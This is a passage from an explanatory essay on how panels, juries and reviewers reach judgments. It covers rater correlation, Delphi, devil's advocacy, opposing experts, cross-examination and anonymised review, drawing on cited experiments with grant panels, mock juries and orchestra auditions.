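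The requests changed who opened the discussion. The average initial score of the opening reviewer was 4.03 out of 6 in the favourable-first group and 2.76 in the other. But the conference accepted 21% of papers in the favourable-first group and 25% in the unfavourable-first group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122), and it is in the opposite direction to what we would expect if people followed the first speaker.

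The signed shift is (21 − 25) / 2, or −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +0.5. Some reviewers didn't do as the organisers asked, so the requests changed who spoke first for only about 44% of papers. Dividing by 0.44, as Anderson and Heaton did for defendants who changed lawyers, gives an upper limit of about one point for the effect of actually speaking first, assuming the requests affected decisions only by changing who spoke first. The limit could be higher for close cases, since the senior scientists rated only 30% of these papers as borderline.

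Reviewers did influence each other, but harmlessly, because they moved towards the average of everyone's initial scores. Favourable reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores a little, unfavourable ones raised theirs, and the average score for a paper rose by 0.01 points in both groups.

Every paper in the experiment had independent reviews, so there is no way to tell whether they caused this result. They may have helped, because a reviewer who has already written down an opinion, and can read two others, has less need to follow the first person to speak. The discussions also took place in writing over several days. A forceful first speaker may have more influence in a room where most members haven't read the proposal, as happens at NIH.

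### What averaging can and cannot remove

Funders average scores because individual reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of *n* raters makes an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two raters have correlation *r*. Each error can be split into a part that the whole panel shares, with variance *rs*², and a part peculiar to the rater, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual parts by *n*:

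variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

For fully independent raters, the variance of the average rating would be *s*²/*n*. So the average of *n* correlated raters is as precise as the average of *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. For nine raters with a correlation of 0.3, that is 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6 independent raters.

| Number of raters | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.6 |
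|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between raters, an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as 3.3 independent raters. This may help explain why Sorrell, McArdle and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications on funding board*, detected no benefit from using more than four outside reviewers. But they measured how well the reviewers' scores predicted the funding board's decisions, not whether those decisions were good.

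The formula also shows how much discussion must reduce error to make the panel's average more accurate. Suppose for illustration that all the agreement in the constructed panels came from shared error. Before the meeting, the average of three reviewers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.09, has an error variance of 0.39*s*². After it, the average of twelve members' ratings, with a correlation of 0.665, has an error variance of 0.69*s*². The panel's average is then more accurate than the three reviewers' only if discussion cuts each member's own error variance by more than 43%. A good discussion might do that by exposing a flaw that two of the three reviewers had missed, but the members' new agreement isn't evidence that it has.

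A related result concerns how closely a panel's average can track the truth. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote a limit from Hogarth (1978) for a panel of unlimited size:

correlation of the average with the truth = (one rater's correlation with the truth) / √(correlation between raters)

If each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality and 0.64 with each other's, the correlation between their average score and true quality can't exceed 0.4 / √0.64, or 0.5, however many raters there are. If the raters' correlation with each other is only 0.25, the limit rises to 0.8. Choosing reviewers who think differently can therefore help, even if none of them is individually better. In economic forecasting, for example, averages across economists from different schools of thought have beaten averages across economists with similar backgrounds. By the same reasoning, the medical reviewers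 should have given more weight to scores from outside their discipline, but they didn't.

In any single case, the shared part of the error is simply a bias. If a champion's lively summary raises every member's score by *b*, the panel's average is

true quality + *b* + average of the individual errors

Adding members to a panel reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not of a bias they share. Suppose the summary makes an application seem one point better than it is, and members' individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On top of the one-point bias, the average rating is then typically off by 0.5 points with nine members and by 0.15 with 100. Both panels still overrate the application by about one point, but the larger panel's average appears more precise. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* cites a finding that larger panels are more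 reliable, but reliability only means that repeating the exercise gives a similar result, which can happen when the same bias affects the ratings each time.

Independent ratings can't remove the effect of a presentation if the members have all heard the same one before rating, so they have to rate the application first. Even then, the ratings protect only against what happens afterwards. If a beautifully written application impresses everyone who reads it, the preliminary scores already contain the bias.

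### Delphi and the nominal group technique

Two older procedures try to keep judgments independent while still letting people exchange reasons. One is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends a question to a group of experts, who answer alone and don't learn who gave which answer. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the spread, often with reasons from experts whose answers were far from the median. The experts reconsider and answer again. After two or more rounds, when the answers have stopped changing much, the coordinator takes the median as the group's judgment.

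Suppose five experts put a project's chance of success at 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 80%. The median is 35%. The expert who answered 80% explains in an anonymous written comment that a similar method recently worked in another field, which the others hadn't known. They can consider this information without being influenced by her voice or fame. In the next round the five answer 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 75%, and the median rises to 50%.

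The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven devised around 1970, brings people into one room but controls when they talk. Members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading them out one at a time, while a facilitator lists them on a board and allows no debate. Next, the group clarifies each idea. Finally, members rank or score the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the results. Members commit to some ideas before hearing anyone else's, but they know who proposed what, so status and charm can still affect the final scores.

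Experiments give modest support to Delphi. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Most of the experiments used students, who answered general-knowledge questions or made short-term forecasts, so they provide little evidence about judging new research.

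In 2011, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong asked 227 people to estimate ten factual percentages and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, nominal groups and ordinary meetings. Delphi improved on the average of people's separate first estimates, while nominal groups improved on it little. None of the participants had special knowledge to share or any reason to push a particular answer, so a controlled procedure had little to correct.

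Delphi works only if the people who know least change their answers most. If everyone moves equally toward the average, the average stays the same. The experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues was in effect one round of Delphi without the reasons, and the reviewers who did not change their answers were the highly cited ones, who had shown no sign of being more accurate. A coordinator who circulates written reasons gives people a better basis for deciding whether to change their answers than their confidence in themselves. But more rounds will not correct an error that every expert made at the start.

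### The price of rating first

A reviewer who has committed to a score may be reluctant to change it after seeing better evidence. At one large machine learning conference in 2016, reviewers changed only 9.8% of scores after seeing the researchers' replies to their criticisms. They may have anchored on their first scores, or they may have found the replies unconvincing.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) separated these explanations using a fake paper and 108 researchers. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw the animation frozen on a frame where the improvement was only 0.02. After this second group had scored the paper, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the full version and let them revise their scores.

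The frozen graph lowered the initial scores for the paper's evidence. A randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of giving a higher score than a reviewer who had seen it, where 50% would mean no difference. After the correction this fell to 49%, so the reviewers seem to have adjusted fully. But the experiment was too small to rule out partial anchoring. If reviewers had adjusted only halfway, a study this size would have had roughly a one in three chance of detecting it. Reviewers could also change their minds easily, because a technical fault was to blame and no colleague had heard them defend the first score. An NIH reviewer who has announced a score to the whole panel has more to lose by changing it, which is a reason to keep preliminary scores private rather than stop collecting them.

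Relying on the preliminary scores alone would lose whatever the panel learns from discussion. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. If a funder supports 15 of 100 proposals and discussion moves ten across the line, five in each direction, it changes a third of the funded projects.

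It is harder to say whether those changes are improvements. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion*, studied panels that met in person or by teleconference. They found that discussion often made scores worse and that its length had little influence on how far they moved. The Finnish panels' agreed scores were also lower than the average of the individual ones. Perhaps one reviewer tells the others about flaws they had missed, in which case the worse scores are deserved. But scores would also get worse if critics refused to move and enthusiasts gave way, as the medical reviewers tended to do. If panels kept uncovering new facts, longer discussions should move scores further, so the weak effect of length counts slightly against the first explanation. However, the effect may also be weak because panels spend longest on the proposals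 where nobody will yield.

In a survey that the American Institute of Biological Sciences sent to more than 13,000 scientists, most respondents thought panel discussion clarified differences of opinion and helped select the best science (AIBS, 2020). But 32% said the chair of their latest panel had been ineffective. Reviewers can report whether a meeting felt fair and informative, but they can't easily tell whether it led them to fund better research.

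Discussion may be most valuable when it includes people who know different things. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that had patients and other non-scientists join the scientists as reviewers in a second phase. Of the 25 proposals with the best scores after that phase, only 13 had been in the top 25 before it. The study had no comparison group, so the change could have come from the new members' scores or from the discussion. Either way, the scientists' first scores could not have reflected what the patients knew.

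A funder could keep both independent ratings and group discussion by having every member score every application before the meeting, but that would take much more reading. On a panel of 12 with 25 applications and three reviewers per application, each member would go from reading about six applications to reading all 25. To reduce the reading, the funder could ask unassigned members for a quick score based on a short summary, and keep all the scores hidden until the discussion was over. The funder could then compare the average scores before and after the discussion, and ask the panel to explain any large change.

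The European Union moved in the opposite direction in 2020. It replaced the numerical scores in experts' individual assessments with written comments and kept the consensus stage that follows, according to a presentation at the Peer Review Congress (2022). Without a score of their own to defend, reviewers may change their minds more easily, but the funder can no longer check the consensus against an average of independent scores.

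## Does an appointed opponent undo a persuasive case?

Independent ratings keep panel members from copying one another, but they can't correct a mistake that every member makes on reading the same persuasive case. Someone has to tell the panel what is wrong with the case, and some organisations appoint a person or a team to do so. An appointed opponent usually reduces support for a case, but often does so about as much for good cases as for bad ones, so the panel's judgement doesn't necessarily improve.

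### Four kinds of opponent

| Opponent | Who prepares the rebuttal | What they can examine | When the panel hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A panel member with instructions to argue against the proposal | Usually only what the other members have seen | During the discussion |
| Red team | People outside the panel whose job is to find flaws | The underlying evidence, with time for their own analysis | Before the discussion, often in writing |
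| Opposing expert | A specialist working for the other side in a trial | The first expert's report, and sometimes the physical evidence | After the first expert, sometimes days later |
| Cross-examination | The other side's lawyer | The witness's report and answers | Straight after the witness's own testimony |

A devil's advocate takes the fewest resources of any appointed opponent and is usually the least informed. If a company leaves a failed trial out of its summary, a devil's advocate who has read only the summary can't mention it, but a red team with the company's records can. The FDA's own reviewers are nearly a red team for its advisory committees.

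The opponents' motives differ too. A devil's advocate gains nothing by winning and may not want to annoy colleagues, while a lawyer or hired expert has a strong incentive to attack the other side's evidence, whether or not it is good.

### Devil's advocates and opposed teams

In the 1980s, management researchers compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. In both, half of a small group typically writes a plan and lists its assumptions. Under devil's advocacy, the other half attacks the plan without proposing an alternative, and the first half revises it until everyone can accept it. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half writes a rival plan based on the opposite assumptions. If the first plan assumes that customers care most about price, the rival plan might assume that they care most about quality. The two halves then debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a final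 plan together.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in groups working on a business strategy case. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

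Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' recommendations with those of their own members. Groups using either adversarial method produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This is a modest standard, since a group can meet it by adopting its best member's plan.

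For a panel facing a persuasive advocate, a more relevant comparison is with people who receive an expert's recommendation and hear no criticism of it. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. In a later article, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk say that past research had found both methods better than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice.

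It is not clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, although the groups took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left the players better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus, and they liked it best, so people don't always resent a structured argument. Some of these contradictions may come from how researchers set up the methods. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already raised serious doubts about those setups, partly because their own results suggested that the order of presentation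 mattered.

These experiments support using some structured criticism rather than none. They are weaker evidence about resisting a skilled advocate, because the groups mostly wrote their own plans instead of judging someone else's pitch. The quality of those plans is also a matter of opinion, since nobody can check whether a plan for a business case would have worked, and a plan that answers objections looks more thorough whether or not it is right.

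### Sincere and assigned dissent

An appointed opponent may have less effect than one who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose contributions the experimenters had scripted. The participant learned that two of them shared her preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. When B dissented, the participant believed either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments either way. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

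The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues concluded from their first comparison of a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. But participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. A second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with, including the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position.

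In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains this by saying that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A colleague who sincerely disagrees forces them to ask why. A competent colleague's sincere disagreement is also evidence that the proposal may be flawed. The mere fact that an appointed critic objects is not, because the critic would have objected to any proposal. Still, when identical arguments have more effect because of who makes them, part of the added effect could be the kind of sway that safeguards are meant to prevent.

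Sincere dissent worked better than assigned dissent in the experiments, but assigned dissent may still be better than none, as the management studies suggest. The experiments also measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they reached the right answer. An appointed opponent might also help in a way that scripted groups can't show, by making it easier for members who already have doubts to speak up. Conformity experiments reviewed in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* found that people were much less likely to go along with a wrong majority when even one other person disagreed with it, and some real jurors vote with the majority while privately preferring another verdict.

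A grant panel could use its preliminary scores to find a sincere opponent. If one reviewer scored a popular application poorly before the meeting, the chair could ask that reviewer to open the case against it. If everyone agrees, the panel has to settle for assigning someone to argue against the application, but it can ask for more than ten minutes of objections. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that makes its staff spend several days writing a paper on why a purchase they have already chosen is a mistake, and then defend the paper under questioning. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, but gives no figures on whether the firm's investments improved.

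### Trusting less or judging better

A rebuttal can make a panel more sceptical, so that it trusts all evidence less, or more sensitive, so that it trusts weak evidence less than strong evidence. Researchers need acceptance rates for both strong and weak cases to tell these effects apart.

Suppose a panel accepts 80% of strong cases and 60% of weak ones, and then begins to hear a rebuttal of every case. If acceptance falls to 50% for strong cases and 30% for weak ones, the panel has become more sceptical but no better at telling strong cases from weak ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. If acceptance falls to 75% and 25% instead, the gap grows to 50 points. The proportion of cases the panel decides correctly, by accepting strong ones and rejecting weak ones, also depends on how many of the cases are strong.

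| Strong cases, as a share of all cases | No rebuttal | Rebuttal that adds only scepticism | Rebuttal that adds sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% right | 66% right | 75% right |
| 50% | 60% right | 60% right | 75% right |
| 80% | 72% right | 54% right | 75% right |

If a rebuttal lowers the acceptance rate of strong and weak cases alike by *d* points, and a fraction *p* of the cases are strong, the share of right decisions changes by *d*(1 − 2*p*). This helps a panel that sees mostly weak cases and harms one that sees mostly strong ones. But a panel can accept fewer cases by raising its threshold, without paying anyone to write rebuttals, so an opponent is worth paying for only if they help the panel tell strong cases from weak ones.

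Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, made this comparison for a warning about mistaken eyewitnesses that New Jersey judges read to jurors. The warning has the same purpose as a rebuttal. They had 335 people watch a murder trial of about 35 minutes. In the weak version, for example, the officer running the identification knew who the suspect was and told the witness afterwards that she had chosen well. Papailiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, one on an older warning and one on 24 slides that taught people how to assess an eyewitness.

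| What jurors received | Convicted on strong evidence | Convicted on weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey experiment: standard instruction | 26% | 23% |
| New Jersey experiment: detailed warning | 12% | 9% |
| Older experiment: no warning | 41% | 3% |
| Older experiment: warning | 7% | 3% |
| Slides experiment: standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Slides experiment: teaching slides | 55% | 16% |

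The New Jersey warning more than halved convictions but left the gap at three points. With about 84 jurors in each group, the gap could have widened or narrowed by up to 16 points without the experiment detecting it, though a gain as large as the one from the slides is very unlikely. The older warning made jurors less sensitive, because they stopped convicting on good evidence too. Only the slides made jurors better at telling good evidence from bad. But the slides experiment used students who read a short trial summary, and a court might struggle to fit in a classroom lesson.

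### Opposing experts

When the US Supreme Court told judges in 1993 to keep unreliable science out of court, it counted on opposing experts and cross-examination to deal with whatever got through. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera published a test of opposing experts in 2008. Mock jurors read about a criminal trial in which the defence's expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the other expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when they heard an opposing expert, but it made no difference whether that expert discussed methods or whether the defence's research was sound.

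Kovera explains in *Expert Evidence* that jurors were sceptical because the disagreement itself suggested to them that experts are "hired guns" and that scientists in the field have not reached agreement. Neither belief helps a juror work out which expert is right. A party with a weak scientific case can exploit this scepticism by hiring an expert to disagree, because doubt about both experts may be all it needs.

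In her doctoral research, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tried to repair the safeguard. She ran three experiments with different materials, including a harassment trial and a murder trial. Ordinary opposing experts again made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony, and the results for her improved versions were unclear. In a later experiment by Kovera and Angela Jones, described in an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the study and how each one undermined its conclusion. This did make jurors more sensitive to those flaws.

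Expert testimony about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory has had similar results. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 12 experiments from before 1995. The testimony increased scepticism in ten of them, but it increased sensitivity in only two of the eight that could detect such an effect.

Some extra scepticism may be justified in these cases. Wise and colleagues cite an estimate that one in three eyewitnesses makes a mistaken identification. If that also held for the witnesses jurors hear, and jurors trusted all of them equally, a general fall in trust would prevent one wrongful conviction for every two rightful convictions lost. People who consider a wrongful conviction more than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal would accept that trade, although they would prefer jurors who could distinguish accurate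 witnesses from mistaken ones.

An opponent who has examined the evidence has more effect than one who criticises the method in general. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) presented a mock robbery trial to 1,716 adults. The conviction rates below come from a 2025 summary, also titled *Battling to a Draw*, by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
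|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution's expert alone | 76% |
| Rebuttal: fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Rebuttal: this print is too poor to compare | 38% |
| Rebuttal: this print is not the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert added 52 points. The general criticism removed about a third of that increase, and the two rebuttals based on a fresh examination removed about three-quarters and five-sixths of it.

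All the jurors who heard fingerprint evidence heard about the same print, so the experiment can't show whether the rebuttals made them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence or only more doubtful. If the prosecution's expert had been right, a mistaken or biased opposing expert would presumably have weakened the case just as much. The jurors' values also affected how they used a rebuttal. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, jurors who thought wrongful acquittals were worse than wrongful convictions still put the chance of guilt at 69% on average, compared with about 55% for the others.

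### Cross-examination

A lawyer who cross-examines an expert can attack the person or the research. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether attacking the research helps. They put 192 students on 32 six-person juries, which heard another version of Cooper and colleagues' dispute over PCBs and cancer. One expert relied on a good study of rats. The other's study had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in an unrealistic way and had not been peer reviewed. The lawyers always questioned both experts about their pay, credentials and past testimony. For half the juries, a lawyer also pointed out the flaws in the weak study.

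| Credibility, from 1 to 6 | Strong expert, before deliberation | Weak expert, before deliberation | Strong expert, after deliberation | Weak expert, after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pay and credentials only | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Questions about the study's flaws as well | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Hearing about the flaws did little to help jurors distinguish between the two experts until they deliberated. They then viewed the stronger expert more favourably and the weaker one less favourably, which shows sensitivity to quality rather than general scepticism. Perhaps the jurors who had understood the point about control groups explained it to the rest. The results for verdicts are less clear. In Salerno and colleagues' statistical model, the extra questions had a substantial benefit, but the raw averages differ by only about one point on a 22-point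 scale of how confidently jurors chose the right side. Those averages rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation with or without the questions.

The design also gave cross-examination an advantage it wouldn't have in court, because only the weak expert faced questions about his methods. A real lawyer would try to find fault with the good study too. When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers a description of an expert's research, the lawyers planned to question a well-designed study's validity as often as a flawed one's, and their questions rarely identified the actual problems. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of the research.

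Some flaws are also too hard for jurors to grasp from a few questions. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises an experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera in which 192 mock jurors considered evidence from a psychologist who had tested a student's intelligence. In one version, she admitted under questioning that her results could be invalid because she had tested only children the school already thought needed remedial classes. Jurors still judged this evidence no differently from better evidence. Cross-examination has worked better when the flaw was a missing control group, which is easier to understand. For example, nobody can tell whether PCBs caused tumours in rats without also counting tumours in rats that got no PCBs.

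### Neutral experts and joint questioning

If jurors distrust experts because each works for one side, a court could appoint a neutral expert or make the two sides' experts work together. Courts in Australia, Canada and England sometimes have the experts work together, a practice nicknamed "hot tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. The judge then tells the court what they agree on. At the hearing, they testify side by side about the rest, question each other, and answer questions from the judge and the lawyers. In English courts, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, the judge chairs this discussion and uses the joint report as the agenda.

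Joint testimony gives each claim an immediate reply from someone competent to judge it, and the joint report should make it harder for an expert to exaggerate the disagreement. But the procedure doesn't seem to make experts less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant in a simulated case was criminally responsible. They classed participants as favouring the prosecution or the defence by their existing attitudes, then randomly assigned them to testify in the traditional way, jointly, or for the court. Prosecution-minded experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence-minded ones did, by 1.87 standard deviations, and working on a joint report did not bring them closer together.

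Only 48 of the 93 participants stayed until the testimony stage, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Because the experts were on the side they already favoured, the huge gap between them mostly reflects their starting attitudes rather than the effect of being hired. This is also a problem for court appointment, since a single neutral expert chosen by the judge may have equally firm opinions and face nobody of equal knowledge to challenge them. Jurors who hear two partisan experts at least know that the question is disputed.

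Perillo and colleagues measured what the experts thought, but joint questioning could help a panel even if no expert changes position. It might also favor the better talker. *Hot-tubbing*, by the consultancy HKA, lists one disadvantage of joint questioning as the risk that one expert may dominate through personality, experience or eloquence.

### When a rebuttal should help

An opponent needs at least as much access to the evidence as the advocate has. In the fingerprint experiment, the experts who had examined the print did far more to change jurors' minds than the one who talked about fingerprints in general. A general warning applies equally to good and bad prints, so it can at most make jurors more sceptical, and only someone who has examined the print in question can tell them whether it is a bad one.

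The opponent also needs an incentive to find real flaws rather than simply to win. Suppose half of all proposals are weak, and a red team finds a serious-sounding objection to 80% of the weak ones and 60% of the strong ones. A panel that can't judge the objection itself should raise its estimate that a proposal is weak from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the red team objected to 80% of weak proposals and 20% of strong ones, the estimate would rise to 80%. An organisation can move towards the second situation by letting the red team report that it found nothing serious, and by judging the team on whether its objections prove correct later rather than on how many proposals it defeats. The lawyers who would challenge every expert are at the opposite extreme, because the fact that they object gives the court no information.

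Panel members must be able to recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Wise and colleagues set a similar test for cross-examination. The lawyer must know what makes a witness unreliable, and the jurors must understand why it matters and be able to apply it to the case. Expert panels should pass this test more often than juries, at least within their members' own fields. For a subtle flaw, the opponent may have to teach the panel before objecting, as the expert with the visual demonstration did.

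Even an opponent who meets these conditions can sway the panel through delivery. In Younan and Martire's experiments, jurors found a rude expert with strong evidence hardly more persuasive than a pleasant one with weak evidence, and a panel could misjudge a rebuttal in the same way. Suppose polish gives either side an advantage of eight percentage points. A polished opponent then cancels out a polished advocate's advantage, as the panel wanted. But the same opponent puts an awkward advocate's case at an undeserved eight-point disadvantage, and a hesitant opponent leaves a polished advocate's advantage in place.

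Delivery and credentials can also help the better side. In the juries that Salerno and colleagues studied, jurors who favoured the stronger science were more likely to get their jury to agree when a larger share of their comments about the experts concerned things like pay and credentials. Perhaps other jurors who hadn't followed the science needed a reason they could understand. The researchers did not control what jurors said, so they can't be sure that these comments won anyone over. A juror on the wrong side could also use the same kind of argument.

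A panel can reduce the influence of the appointed opponent's delivery by asking for the rebuttal in writing, at the same length as the proposal, and by requiring each objection to cite supporting evidence. The advocate could then reply in the same form.

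## Does it help to hide the presenter or to score against fixed criteria?

An organisation can try to limit an advocate's influence by hiding applicants' names, replacing a live pitch with a transcript, or having panel members score a case against fixed criteria before they form an overall view. It can also warn members about bias. Hiding applicants' identities sometimes changes who gets chosen, but researchers have rarely checked whether the choices improve. The evidence that structured scoring improves accuracy is stronger, though it comes mostly from job interviews.

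### Auditions behind a screen

Most major American orchestras began auditioning musicians behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Candidates played under a number, and some orchestras laid a carpet so that footsteps wouldn't reveal a candidate's sex. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Goldin and Rouse used the audition records of eight orchestras to test whether the screen helped women. They compared how the same musicians did with and without it, so that differences in ability between candidates wouldn't distort the result.

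| Stage | Change in women's chance of success with a screen, relative to men's | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, no semifinal to follow | +11 points | 7 |
| Preliminary round before a semifinal | −3 points | 25 |
| Semifinal | −24 points | 13 |
| Final | +33 points | 18 |
| Hired, all auditions | +1 point | 1 |

None of these estimates is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Goldin and Rouse admitted that some of their results were imprecise, but still concluded that the screen raised women's chances by 50% in certain preliminary rounds and severalfold in finals, claims that became famous. The statistician Andrew Gelman later complained that he could not work out where the 50% came from, according to The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). It may come from the raw figures for preliminary rounds, in which women advanced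 19.3% of the time without a screen and 28.6% with one. The claim about finals rests on very little data. Among musicians who had played in finals both ways, women won in 4 of 17 performances behind the screen and 2 of 23 without it.

Jonatan Pallesen argues in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that one of the main results falls below the 0.05 significance threshold only because the researchers ran so many tests. Correcting for eight tests raises its p-value from 0.042 to about 0.33. He also points out that in a simple comparison of all candidates, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens attracted weaker female candidates, but say they could not show this.

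The criticism shows that the evidence is weak, but the screen may still have had an effect. Fewer than 3% of candidates won an audition, so even a one-percentage-point increase would matter to women's careers, and this study was too small to detect it. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) report in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing screens.

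Goldin and Rouse suggest that the negative result for semifinals may have arisen because some committees wanted more women in the final and could favour them only when they could see them. Similarly, in a trial with more than 2,000 managers in the Australian public service, managers shortlisted fewer women when the researchers removed signs of sex from the applications, according to Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*. Concealment removes favouritism in either direction, so its effect on a group depends on how the panel treated that group before.

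A French study, *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), supports the same point with better data. It analysed 1,339 performances at 13 orchestras, all from later rounds. Its model implies that on an instrument with 10% female players, a woman's odds of advancing were about 1.5 times a man's behind a screen, but only half a man's without one. On an instrument with 75% female players, a woman's odds were about half a man's behind the screen and twice a man's without it. Parodi and colleagues think that a woman who keeps playing the trombone through years of training, when few women do, is probably very good, and that juries who can see her underrate her.

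This reading assumes that juries behind a screen choose the better player. That is reasonable for an orchestra, where sound is most of the job, but both studies measured who advanced, and neither followed how well the chosen musicians played afterwards.

### Anonymous applications

NIH ran a large trial of anonymous grant review because Black scientists were much less likely than White scientists to win its grants. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) removed names and institutions from copies of 1,200 real applications. Three reviewers scored each original and three others scored the redacted copy, all in writing, without meeting. The applications came from Black scientists, White scientists matched to them on earlier scores, career stage and other features, and a random group of White scientists.

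| Average score (1 is best, 9 is worst) | Names shown | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White applicants, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White applicants, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing the names roughly halved the gap in scores between Black and White applicants, but only because White applicants scored worse. The main test compared the change for Black applicants with the change for matched White applicants, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). A secondary test with the random group found a significant difference.

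Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers who recognise a respected scientist or university may assume that the details are sound, in which case anonymity removes an unearned advantage. Or established scientists, who are more often White, may have relied on reviewers knowing who they were. A leading user of a technique might not describe it fully, and the proposal then looks incomplete without the name. If that is the cause, applicants would include the details once they knew that review was anonymous, and the gap would return.

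The trial gives some support to the idea that prestige matters. Other things being equal, reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution had little NIH funding gave scores almost half a point worse, while those who guessed that the applicant was Black gave slightly better ones. But reviewers guessed after scoring, so they may have guessed that the institution had little funding because they already thought the proposal was weak. In another experiment, researchers put typically White or Black names on NIH applications and found "little to no" bias. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* criticises them for not checking systematically whether reviewers had guessed the experiment's purpose.

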